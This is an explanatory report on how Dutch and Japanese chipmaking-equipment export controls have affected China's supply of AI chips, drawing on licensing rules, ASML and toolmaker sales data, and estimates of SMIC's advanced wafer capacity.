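# The measured effect of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking-equipment controls on China's supply of AI chips

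## What do the Dutch and Japanese controls restrict, and how does that touch an AI chip?

Several of the companies that build chipmaking machines are based in the Netherlands and Japan. Both governments require a licence to export the most capable of those machines to China. Since 2019, the Dutch government has withheld the most advanced kind of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns with light. In 2023 both countries began requiring licences for a longer list of equipment, and they have extended their lists since. The 2023 controls came after the United States had restricted its own toolmakers and then, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), called on the two countries to take similar steps.

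AI chips are among the products that need these machines. An AI chip is a processor for the very large volume of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. China's leading domestic line is Ascend, from the telecoms and electronics company Huawei. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, owns the Chinese factories with the most advanced process for making such chips. The Dutch government justified its controls by arguing that advanced semiconductors can contribute to high-grade military systems and weapons of mass destruction, and its licensing rule does not mention AI. Measuring the controls' effect on the supply of AI chips therefore requires tracing how they affect the factories that make them.

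### From a wafer to an AI chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds the circuit on it one layer at a time. For each layer, the factory deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine, or scanner, then shines light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film where the resist is gone. Cleaning and heat treatment (annealing) follow, and inspection machines check for defects and misaligned patterns. An advanced wafer goes through these steps dozens of times and spends about three months in the factory.

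A handful of firms supply most of the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the densest chips. It also sells most of the immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which project light of a longer wavelength through a film of water and are the best kind that China has been able to buy. Nikon of Japan is the other established seller of immersion scanners, while Canon, also Japanese, makes simpler scanners that work in air. The large suppliers of etching and deposition equipment are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which also dominates the market for machines that apply and develop photoresist. ASM International, a smaller Dutch company, specialises in equipment that deposits films one atomic layer at a time. The American firm KLA leads in inspection equipment.

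When the last layer is done, the factory tests the wafer and saws it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Yield is the share of dies that work. To make a finished AI chip, a packaging plant usually mounts one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. The memory comes from different factories, which also need etching and deposition tools. An export control on a machine can therefore affect an AI chip through its logic or its memory.

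### Why a factory without EUV prints one layer several times

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and on its numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The Dutch licensing rule uses the standard formula:

$$\text{resolution} = \frac{K \times \lambda}{NA}, \qquad K = 0.25$$

Immersion scanners and the best "dry" scanners both use 193 nm light. In an immersion scanner, water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35, so the formula gives 36 nm, compared with 52 nm for the dry machine. For an EUV scanner, which uses 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, it gives 10 nm. Dutch and Japanese officials both set their licence threshold at 45 nm, which separates immersion machines from dry ones.

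Resolution here means half the distance at which lines repeat, so an immersion scanner can at best print lines that repeat about every 72 nm. The finest wiring in a 7 nm-class process ("7 nm" is only a label) repeats roughly every 40 nm. An EUV scanner can print that in a single exposure. A factory with only immersion DUV has to build the layer from several exposures and etches, a technique called multi-patterning. SMIC's 7 nm-class process, N+2, depends on multi-patterning.

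One way to do this is to split the pattern over two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and then prints and etches the lines in between. The weak point is overlay, the accuracy with which one exposure lines up with those beneath it. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide, a second exposure that lands 2.4 nm to one side shrinks every other gap by 12 per cent, and a 1.5 nm error shrinks it by 7.5 per cent. Gaps that are too narrow leak current or short-circuit, and dies fail. The Dutch rules use 1.5 nm and 2.4 nm as overlay thresholds.

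Another method needs only one exposure to form the lines. The factory prints a coarse set of ridges, deposits an even film over them, etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls, and removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, which serve as the mask for lines at half the original spacing. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. Because film thickness sets the distance between lines, the method requires less of the scanner, but the deposition and etching tools must work extremely uniformly. The factory must also cut the long parallel lines into useful shapes, and each cut takes an exposure that must land on the right line.

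Either way, a factory without EUV gets fewer finished wafers from each scanner, because each wafer has to go through it more often. The layer also needs several times as many deposition, etching and cleaning steps, any of which can ruin a die. Controls on etching or deposition tools therefore affect a factory without EUV more than one that has it. Much of the potential effect of Japan's list comes from this, because the list includes many deposition tools.

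### Controls on a country and controls on a buyer

A country-wide control requires a licence to sell an item to any Chinese company, while an entity-based control applies only to buyers the government has named. The main American example of an entity-based control is the Entity List, to which the US Commerce Department added SMIC in December 2020. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell goods under American jurisdiction to SMIC, and the department said it would presumptively refuse licences for items needed only to make chips at 10 nm and below.

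The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules do not formally single out China or any company. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the Dutch requirement covers exports to every destination outside the European Union. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, stresses in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the Japanese controls apply regardless of destination, although much press coverage took China to be the target. Both sets of controls therefore apply to any customer in China.

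An entity-based rule still lets an unlisted company buy the machine, even if it is next door to a listed one. A country-wide rule closes that gap, but any company, including SMIC, can still buy equipment that falls just outside the technical threshold. Neither rule is a ban, because a ministry can license the sale.

### 2019 to 2022: EUV, then the American rules

SMIC had ordered an EUV machine, and ASML had a Dutch licence to ship it, but the licence expired in mid-2019. After a lobbying campaign by the Trump administration, the Dutch government did not renew it, and no EUV scanner has gone to a Chinese chipmaker since. ASML still needed no Dutch licence to ship any DUV scanner to SMIC or other buyers.

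On 7 October 2022 the United States greatly expanded its controls, requiring licences for certain deposition tools sent anywhere in China. American suppliers also needed a licence to send almost anything to a Chinese plant that produced logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below (or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations), or memory chips past stated densities. US citizens and residents needed one to support such plants. American firms could still legally sell most tools to factories making older chips, and Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell nearly all their machines that fell outside American jurisdiction. A Chinese factory that lost access to an American etcher could therefore turn to Tokyo Electron for another, which the United States wanted to prevent.

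### 2023: Japan's 23 items and the first Dutch immersion rule

Japan moved first, with an ordinance that its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued on 23 May 2023. The ordinance took effect on 23 July and added 23 kinds of equipment to the export control list. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) lists eleven items for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for annealing and inspection. Taipei Times (2023) reported that about ten Japanese firms, including Tokyo Electron, would need licences for a wider range of equipment than observers had expected, and attributed the decision to months of American lobbying.

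Some entries on Japan's list affect a factory like SMIC's more than others. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) translates the draft entries, and five of the 23 concern EUV alone: the protective films (pellicles) for EUV masks, the equipment to make them, tools for EUV resist, tools for the reflective coating on EUV masks, and mask inspection. A chipmaker with no EUV scanner has little present use for any of these, but they would matter if China built its own scanner. Other entries affect what Chinese factories do now. One covers tools that deposit carbon hard masks, which are tough films that hold a pattern through repeated etching. Chen, in *Photolithography and thin film deposition equipment export to China*, connects hard-mask deposition with multi-patterning. Another entry covers etching of holes more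 than thirty times as deep as they are wide, a shape typical of memory chips.

The draft also listed scanners with a wavelength of 193 nm or more and a resolution of 45 nm or less, with no condition on overlay. That wording would cover every immersion scanner Nikon makes, including old models. Dry scanners and the many Japanese etching, deposition and cleaning tools below the listed specifications stayed outside these controls for all Chinese customers, though Japan's general rules on military end use still applied.

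Exporters to China face a stricter or looser procedure depending on the type of licence. Jiji Press reported that shipments to China need individual permission from METI, while exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions. Nakagawa and colleagues describe an alternative to the individual permit, a bulk licence for repeated exports to the same customer, with which the exporter must have an ongoing business relationship. Exports to China are eligible for this type of bulk licence but not for the more general ones. METI has discretion over whether to grant such licences for advanced tools.

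The Dutch government announced its plans on 8 March 2023, and ASML said that day, in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), that it would need licences to export its most advanced immersion systems. The government gazette, Staatscourant, published the rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. It requires an export licence for scanners that use light with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer and have both a resolution of 45 nm or less and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. Overlay here is the error in aligning a new pattern with an earlier one when the same machine prints both, and it is usually larger when a factory moves wafers between scanners.

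The rule also covers software, technology and specially designed parts for the listed machines, and three kinds of deposition tool. One kind lays down the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year afterwards, but these figures don't show how many machines each application would cover.

The Dutch text names no models, but ASML explained, in a statement reproduced in Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*, that the requirement applied to the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion systems, and that the Dutch government did not control its other DUV machines. Dutch law therefore still allowed any Chinese chipmaker to order the NXT:2000i's predecessor, the NXT:1980Di, which prints equally fine lines but aligns them slightly less accurately (ASML's specifications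 give an overlay of 1.6 nm, compared with 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i). Chipmakers outside China had used machines of that generation for 7 nm-class processes before they turned to EUV.

### 2024: the older immersion models

The United States closed part of this gap on its own. In October 2023 it extended its equipment rules, effective 17 November, to scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm that were bound for advanced factories in China. It claimed jurisdiction over these machines even if they were made abroad and contained very little American technology. The affected models were ASML's Dutch-made NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML could still sell them to Chinese factories making older chips, but it now needed US permission to sell them to advanced ones.

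A year later, the Dutch government took over that licensing. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published on 6 September 2024 and in force the next day, added scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm. The legal reach grew, because the American requirement depended on what the factory made, while the Dutch one applies to any buyer outside the EU. The practical change was probably smaller, because sales to advanced plants already required a licence, and the ministry expected only nine applications at first and five a year after that.

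Immersion scanners have thus come under licence in stages:

| ASML machine | Before September 2023 | September 2023 to September 2024 | Since 7 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Dutch licence; withheld from China since 2019 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Immersion, overlay of 1.50 nm or less (NXT:2000i and later) | No Dutch licence | Dutch licence for any buyer outside the EU | Unchanged |
| Immersion, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm (NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i) | No Dutch licence | No Dutch licence; American licence for advanced Chinese factories from November 2023 | Dutch licence for any buyer outside the EU |
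| Dry DUV | No Dutch licence | No Dutch licence | No Dutch licence |

Japan revised its own list at almost the same time, effective 8 September 2024. According to METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2024), the ministry adjusted the thresholds of seven of the 23 items in light of other countries' controls, to secure a level playing field. Going by the order of the 2023 list, the seven are four deposition tools, two cleaning tools and, apparently, the immersion scanner. METI's overview does not give the new thresholds, so it does not show whether the Japanese and Dutch overlay limits now match. The same revision added controls on scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips and on technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design that succeeds the one used in 7 nm-class chips.

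In December 2024 the United States tightened its rules again, adding about 140 entities to its Entity List and restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. It also extended its jurisdiction to many more foreign-made chipmaking tools, but exempted countries such as the Netherlands and Japan that had comparable controls.

### 2025 and 2026: measurement, upgrades and software

Later Dutch controls cover equipment used around the scanner. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), published on 15 January and in force from 1 April, required licences for several more deposition and cleaning tools, inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, and certain instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm. Overlay measurement is important to a factory that relies on multi-patterning, because engineers can correct a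 misalignment only if they can measure it. The ministry also included software for computational lithography, which adjusts DUV masks in advance to offset printing distortions.

One entry affects machines already in China. It covers equipment designed to raise the output of a controlled immersion scanner by 1 per cent or more, so a Dutch upgrade that lets a Chinese factory's existing scanner process more wafers an hour now requires a licence. Repair and routine servicing are separate questions. Simpler inspection tools stayed outside the list for all buyers.

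Japan's next additions took effect on 28 May 2025, according to METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025) lists certain chip testing equipment, photomasks, annealing machines and tools that lower the error rate of lithography machines. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a compliance software vendor, also lists mask-writing tools and nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it. Canon sells nanoimprint machines, so the additions blocked a possible substitute for EUV.

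In October 2025 Japan also strengthened its checks on buyers. According to Hamamoto, exporters must now check the end use and end user of ordinary integrated circuits and inspection equipment even when these are not on the technical lists, and METI's End User List of organisations that call for scrutiny grew to 835. The list is the nearest Japanese counterpart to the American Entity List, but a listing triggers a check and does not by itself forbid a sale.

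The equipment lists have barely changed since then. On 15 November 2025, scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less moved from the Dutch national list to the common EU list, while those between 1.50 and 2.40 nm stayed on the national one, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). Exporters anywhere in the EU now need a licence for the more precise scanners, but the change was only administrative for ASML, which already needed one. Japan added three items from 14 February 2026: certain metal powders, equipment for synthesising peptides, and modules with reprogrammable logic. None is a chipmaking tool, as METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025) shows. Hamamoto found no newly enacted change to the Japanese semiconductor controls as of 6 November 2026, only a proposal that had opened for comment on 19 October. The American MATCH Act, which would restrict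 ASML's business in China far more severely, was still a bill on 26 November, when the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

### From a refused licence to a lab's computing power

A refused licence affects an AI lab only at the end of a chain. Fewer or worse tools may limit the number of wafers that a factory can start each month. They may also lower the share of dies that work, for instance through poorer overlay. Fewer working dies may mean fewer finished chips, and fewer chips may leave Chinese labs with less computing power. The production part of the chain comes down to simple arithmetic:

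$$\text{chips per month} = Y_p \times \min\left(\frac{W \times D \times Y_d}{n},\ \frac{M}{m}\right)$$

Here *W* is the number of wafers the factory devotes to AI chips each month, *D* the number of dies on a wafer, *Y<sub>d</sub>* the share of dies that work, and *n* the number of logic dies in one chip. *M* is the monthly supply of memory stacks, *m* the number of stacks each chip needs, and *Y<sub>p</sub>* the share of packaged chips that pass their final test. The controls on scanners and most other tools affect *W* and *Y<sub>d</sub>*, while controls on memory tools and the American restrictions on HBM itself affect *M*.

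The effect of the Dutch and Japanese rules is hard to infer from production figures because, in the formula, the scarcer input limits output. While memory is scarcer, gaining or losing a scanner at SMIC does not change the number of finished chips, but once logic is scarcer, each lost wafer removes all the chips it would have supplied. Stockpiles can delay a control's effect by years, because a factory can install machines it bought before the rule took effect and a chip designer can use dies or memory it stored earlier. A lab's computing power also depends on how fast each chip runs and on the foreign chips the lab can buy or rent.

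## Did Chinese purchases of Dutch and Japanese tools fall?

Chinese purchases rose steeply in the first two years of the Dutch and Japanese controls and have fallen only modestly since. ASML sold €2.9 billion of equipment and services to China in 2022, the last year before the Netherlands required an export licence for any immersion scanner, and €10.2 billion in 2024. Its forecast for 2026 implies sales to China of roughly €9 billion, about three times the 2022 figure.

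| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales | Immersion scanners sold to China | New equipment controls in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €2.7bn | 15% | – | None (EUV already withheld) |
| 2022 | €2.9bn | 14% | about 21 | US, October |
| 2023 | €7.3bn | 26% | about 56 | Japan, July; Netherlands, September; US, November |
| 2024 | €10.2bn | 36% | about 90 | Netherlands and Japan, September; US, December |
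| 2025 | about €9.4bn (estimate) | about 29% | – | Netherlands, April; Japan, May |
| 2026 | about €8.9bn (forecast) | about 20% | – | None |

The sales for 2021 to 2024 come from ASML's annual reports. The scanner counts are the worldwide totals in those reports (81, 125 and 129 immersion machines) multiplied by the percentage that went to China. The percentages come from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which obtained sales data from ASML.

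The 2025 figure is a rough estimate. ASML had sales of €32.7 billion that year, including €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines, which leaves €24.5 billion for new systems. China had bought about a third by October, according to GuruFocus' *ASML beats order estimates but warns of sharp China slowdown* (2025). A third of €24.5 billion is about €8.2 billion, and Chinese customers probably spent about another €1.3 billion on servicing and upgrades, as they had in 2024.

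Press reports give very different percentages for China's share of ASML's sales in the same period because some count machines and others measure revenue, with or without servicing. China bought 59 per cent of the lithography machines ASML sold in 2024 but accounted for only 36 per cent of its revenue, because the far more expensive EUV machines all went elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026) gives 41 per cent and calls it a share of units, but the figure fits China's share of system sales by value, excluding servicing. Single quarters are also a poor guide because the share fluctuates. It was 47 per cent of system sales in the third quarter of 2024, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025), and The Edge Singapore reported a jump from 27 to 42 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2025.

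### A smaller share of a much larger total

In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected sales to China to "decline significantly" in 2026 from their 2024 and 2025 levels, as Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025) reported. The company then estimated that China would account for about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said this would be around €7.5 billion in a Dutch radio interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Roger Dassen on China*.

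The percentage has not changed since, but ASML has raised its sales forecast. In July it raised the forecast for the year to between €43 and €45 billion. Dassen said that 20 per cent now applied to a higher base, and that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips serving the domestic market. By October the forecast was €44 to €45 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). At 20 per cent, sales to China would be about €8.9 billion.

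China's share of ASML's sales falls from 36 to 20 per cent between 2024 and 2026, mostly because sales to other countries grow. Sales to China fall by only about 13 per cent, from €10.2 billion, while sales to the rest of the world roughly double, from about €18 billion to €36 billion, as chipmakers add capacity for AI. If sales to China had stayed at €10.2 billion, its share would still have dropped to about 22 per cent.

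The 2026 figure could still be lower. The blogger 邱 (2026), in *阿斯麦在中国销售额由40%降至14%，荷兰领导人真急了*, puts China's share at 19 per cent in the first quarter and 14 per cent in the second, without giving a source. If he is right, ASML sold China at most about €3 billion in the first half of the year. To meet its forecast, it would have to sell China nearly €6 billion more in the second half, which is between a fifth and a quarter of its total expected sales for that period.

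ASML sold 327 lithography machines worldwide in 2025, 91 fewer than in 2024, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. It sold about as many immersion scanners as in 2024 and no fewer EUV machines, so the drop must have come in dry scanners, which don't need a Dutch licence. China bought around 157 of the 245 or so dry scanners that ASML sold in 2024, and the rest of the world only about 88, so Chinese chipmakers very probably account for most of the drop. Export rules can't directly explain a fall in sales of machines they don't cover, although Tom's Hardware attributes the 2025 decline in Chinese sales to American and Dutch rules.

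### What five toolmakers told Congress

The best evidence on other toolmakers is a study that the House Select Committee on the CCP published in October 2025. Over eleven months, the committee collected data from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The five companies sell an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment. The data cover their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025.

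The committee found that the five companies' sales to China were $38 billion in fiscal 2024, which was 39 per cent of their combined revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. The percentages imply that Chinese purchases were about $23 billion in 2022, a quarter of the five firms' revenue at the time, and that sales to the rest of the world fell from about $69 billion to $60 billion over those two years. That fall raised China's share a little, but most of the increase came from growth in Chinese buying.

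According to the study, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion of goods and services to Chinese firms on American restriction lists in fiscal 2024. This was 21.3 per cent of its Chinese revenue, which was therefore about $5.8 billion, or around 44 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Sales to the listed firms were smaller in 2023 but made up 24.6 per cent of Chinese revenue, so its total Chinese revenue must have grown by at least 15 per cent in a year. However, fiscal 2024 ended in March 2024, so only its last eight months fell under Japan's 2023 controls, and all of it came before the revision of September 2024.

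ASML's data are more detailed. The committee reports the share of each type of machine that went to China, by number of units:

| Type of ASML machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Chinese chipmakers also changed which models they bought, and this is the clearest effect of a Dutch control in any sales figures. Orders from China for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, two of the immersion scanners that the Dutch government put under licence in September 2023, dropped to zero in 2024. Orders for the next best model, the older NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. Most Chinese factories could still buy that model without a licence until September 2024.

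Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies on American government lists fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million, while sales to such companies by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The American toolmakers went from selling more to these buyers than their two foreign competitors combined to selling less than a fifth as much. The figures for each year cover companies that were then on at least one of three lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that restricts investment, and a Pentagon list of companies with military ties.

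The committee's conclusion that American firms face tighter limits than their competitors is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how many sales the foreign firms gained as a result. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so its scanners did not replace American ones. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research and could have taken sales from them. Total sales to restricted buyers also rise when the US government adds companies to its lists. After it added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, a foreign supplier's ordinary sales to YMTC counted toward the total even if they hadn't increased. Early data for 2025 show ASML and Tokyo Electron selling less to listed firms than in 2024, though still more than in 2022.

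The committee advocates tighter controls. It wants the United States and its allies to ban sales to China of any tool that can handle 300 mm wafers, and it wants Washington to impose the ban on Dutch and Japanese firms if their governments refuse. It describes toolmakers as selling the "forges" of future weapons. A high sales figure supports its case that the present controls are too weak. But both parties took part in the investigation, the numbers came from the companies, and the committee gave each company a chance to respond to its findings.

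The data also have limits. Most of the underlying documents are not public, and the committee assumed that the companies' information was accurate. The five companies' fiscal years end in different months. Sales to China include those to foreign-owned factories there, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an. American sales to firms already on a list fell by 56 per cent according to the main text but grew by 16 per cent according to a footnote, where two definitions seem to be swapped. The study also leaves out Nikon, Canon, ASM International and every other Dutch or Japanese toolmaker, so it provides little evidence about Japan's controls beyond their effect on one large company.

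### Buying ahead, or buying what was still legal?

Purchases surged just as the controls arrived. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued that Chinese chipmakers had most likely bought early because they expected further bans. The American government had said since 2022 that it would update its controls every year, so chipmakers had good reason to order the next year's machines early.

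Remarks by toolmakers' executives support this. CSIS cites July 2024 earnings calls in which the chief executives of ASML and ASM International said Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment and spare parts they had already bought. In August, a Lam Research executive also said Chinese customers were building up inventory. CSIS inferred that many machines were still uninstalled. The inference is reasonable, but neither the executives nor CSIS gave a count of idle machines, and outsiders cannot tell how large the stock was or how much of it was suitable for advanced chips.

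Toolmakers have also offered a more ordinary explanation, a backlog of Chinese orders. Some told the House Select Committee on the CCP that customers outside China cut their investment in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. ASML similarly said it had "underserved" China before 2022 and then worked through the backlog, heise online reported. Dassen called the decline he expected in 2026 a normalisation, not a sign of stockpiling, according to GuruFocus.

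A backlog fits the timing well and would explain how deliveries could more than double within a year. But it doesn't rule out buying ahead, because a company that ordered in 2021 may already have feared a ban. CSIS notes that in 2019, when no significant American control applied to YMTC, the company put more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to work on removing American technology from its supply chain. ASML also has a commercial interest in using the word "normalisation", since investors would worry more if a customer were stockpiling unused scanners.

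Another reason Chinese chipmakers could buy so much is that the rules allowed most of what they wanted. Many of the uncontrolled etching, deposition and cleaning tools work for both old and new processes. The committee calls these tools "node-agnostic" and sees them as the main gap in the country-wide controls.

If Chinese chipmakers were mostly stockpiling tools during the surge, their purchases should have slumped in the years after it, once they had enough. If they were mostly buying legal tools for factories they were building, purchases should have held up until the rules changed or the building stopped.

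Judging by the figures so far, legal buying probably explains the level of sales, and buying ahead part of the peak. Purchases eased after 2024, as the executives had predicted, and the drop in sales of uncontrolled dry scanners looks more like a pause by well-stocked customers than an effect of an export ban. But ASML's forecast for its 2026 sales in China is far above its sales there in any year before 2023, and the forecast rose during the year. Fouquet expects the construction of new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Stockpiling could explain several years of purchases at this level only if the stockpile kept growing.

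Early ordering by Chinese chipmakers may well be growing because the pending American MATCH Act gives them a new reason to stockpile, so 2026 is an imperfect test. Estimates of the sales ASML would lose under the bill also show how much trade the current rules allow. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, nearly as much as the company expects to sell to China this year. *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026) reports a smaller expected loss of about 10 per cent of ASML's projected revenue, which is roughly half of what China now contributes.

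Since September 2024 Chinese customers have needed a Dutch licence for every immersion scanner, but ASML's sales to China have held up. Sales in euros don't show whether this is because the Dutch government has approved many of the applications or because customers have spent their money on dry scanners, measuring equipment and servicing.

### How a stockpile delays a control

Suppose a chipmaker needs ten new scanners a year for its planned expansion. It expects a ban, so it buys twenty a year for two years and installs only half of them. When the ban comes, it has twenty machines in crates and can keep expanding at the planned pace for two more years. Someone who looks at sales will see a surge and then a collapse, while someone who counts finished wafers will see neither. The ban first slows the factory two years after it takes effect, and even then it only stops the expansion, because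 the machines already installed keep working. In general:

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\text{machines in storage}}{\text{machines needed per year}}$$

Stored spare parts postpone a shortage of parts in the same way.

Stockpiling can delay the effect of the controls only until the scarcest type of tool runs out. A new production line needs scanners, etchers, deposition chambers and inspection machines in fixed proportions, so twenty spare scanners are of little use to a factory that has run out of machines for measuring overlay. The buyer also has to guess years ahead which manufacturing process it will use. Immersion scanners can serve several generations of chips, but some more specialised tools are harder to reuse.

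Sales figures are misleading in the short run. When a government announces a control months before it takes effect, as the Dutch did in March 2023, customers can buy in the meantime, and sales may rise because they take the control seriously. High sales in 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence that the controls had failed, and lower sales in 2026 are weak evidence that they are working.

### Why the total says little about advanced chips

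Most of the equipment China buys goes into factories for older chips. CSIS concluded that the controls had changed the mix of demand but not its overall course. China bought fewer advanced tools and more tools for older processes than it otherwise would have, while the advanced tools went to places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. This has hardly hurt ASML. Dassen told analysts in July 2024 that the company models global demand for wafers and doesn't mind which country makes them.

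Total purchases can hold steady even if China loses access to the few machines that an advanced logic line depends on. If the Dutch government blocked the sale of twenty immersion scanners at, say, $80 million each, Chinese purchases would fall by $1.6 billion, or about 4 per cent of the $38 billion that the five toolmakers earned in China in fiscal 2024. A few more orders for dry scanners and etchers would completely offset that drop. Yet twenty scanners could make up a large part of an advanced production line at a company like SMIC.

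Sales could also fall sharply because makers of older chips had built too many factories, while the advanced lines continued to receive every tool they needed. Even a count of immersion scanners wouldn't show how many went to advanced lines, because the same NXT:1980i can make 28 nm chips for cars or 7 nm-class chips for Huawei. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that Chinese firms ordered many of these scanners in the name of factories for older chips and may be diverting some to advanced ones, but it doesn't say how many. It also found limited growth in China's advanced logic capacity since 2020, despite the record purchases.

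## How much advanced chipmaking capacity has SMIC built?

At the end of 2025 SMIC could probably start between 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below, with the lower half of that range more likely. All the estimates come from outsiders, who don't all count the same thing and many of whom rely on unnamed industry sources.

### The competing estimates

The baseline estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity, from October 2023, is 35,000 wafers a month across SN1 and SN2, its two advanced factories in Shanghai. It comes from an industry source cited in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, and covers all wafers with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that SMIC uses at 14 nm and below. About a third of that capacity, or some 12,000 wafers a month, went to 7 nm chips.

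By March 2025 SMIC's 7 nm capacity had risen to 20,000 wafers a month, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of the year. The investment bank Jefferies, quoted in The National (2025), forecast that SMIC would have nearly 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2025, spread over Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the estimate conservative.

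Five months later, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower number, citing sources who said that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers at the 7 nm and potentially 5 nm "performance levels", according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). China's target was 100,000 within one to two years, and some sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Neither TrendForce's article nor Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) specifies whether these figures are monthly or annual. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats them as monthly, the only reading that makes sense.

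Morgan Stanley counted only the wafers that SMIC uses for AI chips, mostly Huawei's, and estimated 7,000 a month in 2025 and 18,000 by 2027 (Zafar, *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*). UBS's broader estimate was 30,000 to 50,000 for several "advanced" Chinese factories in 2025. UBS called this "combined capacity expansion", which could mean either the factories' total capacity or the capacity they added that year. Tom's Hardware takes it to be China's existing capacity at 28 nm and below, which would leave far less for 7 nm.

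| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | October 2023 | SMIC, all FinFET capacity | 35,000, of which about 12,000 at 7 nm |
| CSIS | March 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm | 20,000; target of 50,000 by end-2025 |
| Jefferies | June 2025 | SMIC, "advanced node" capacity | nearly 50,000 in 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC, capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 by end-2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
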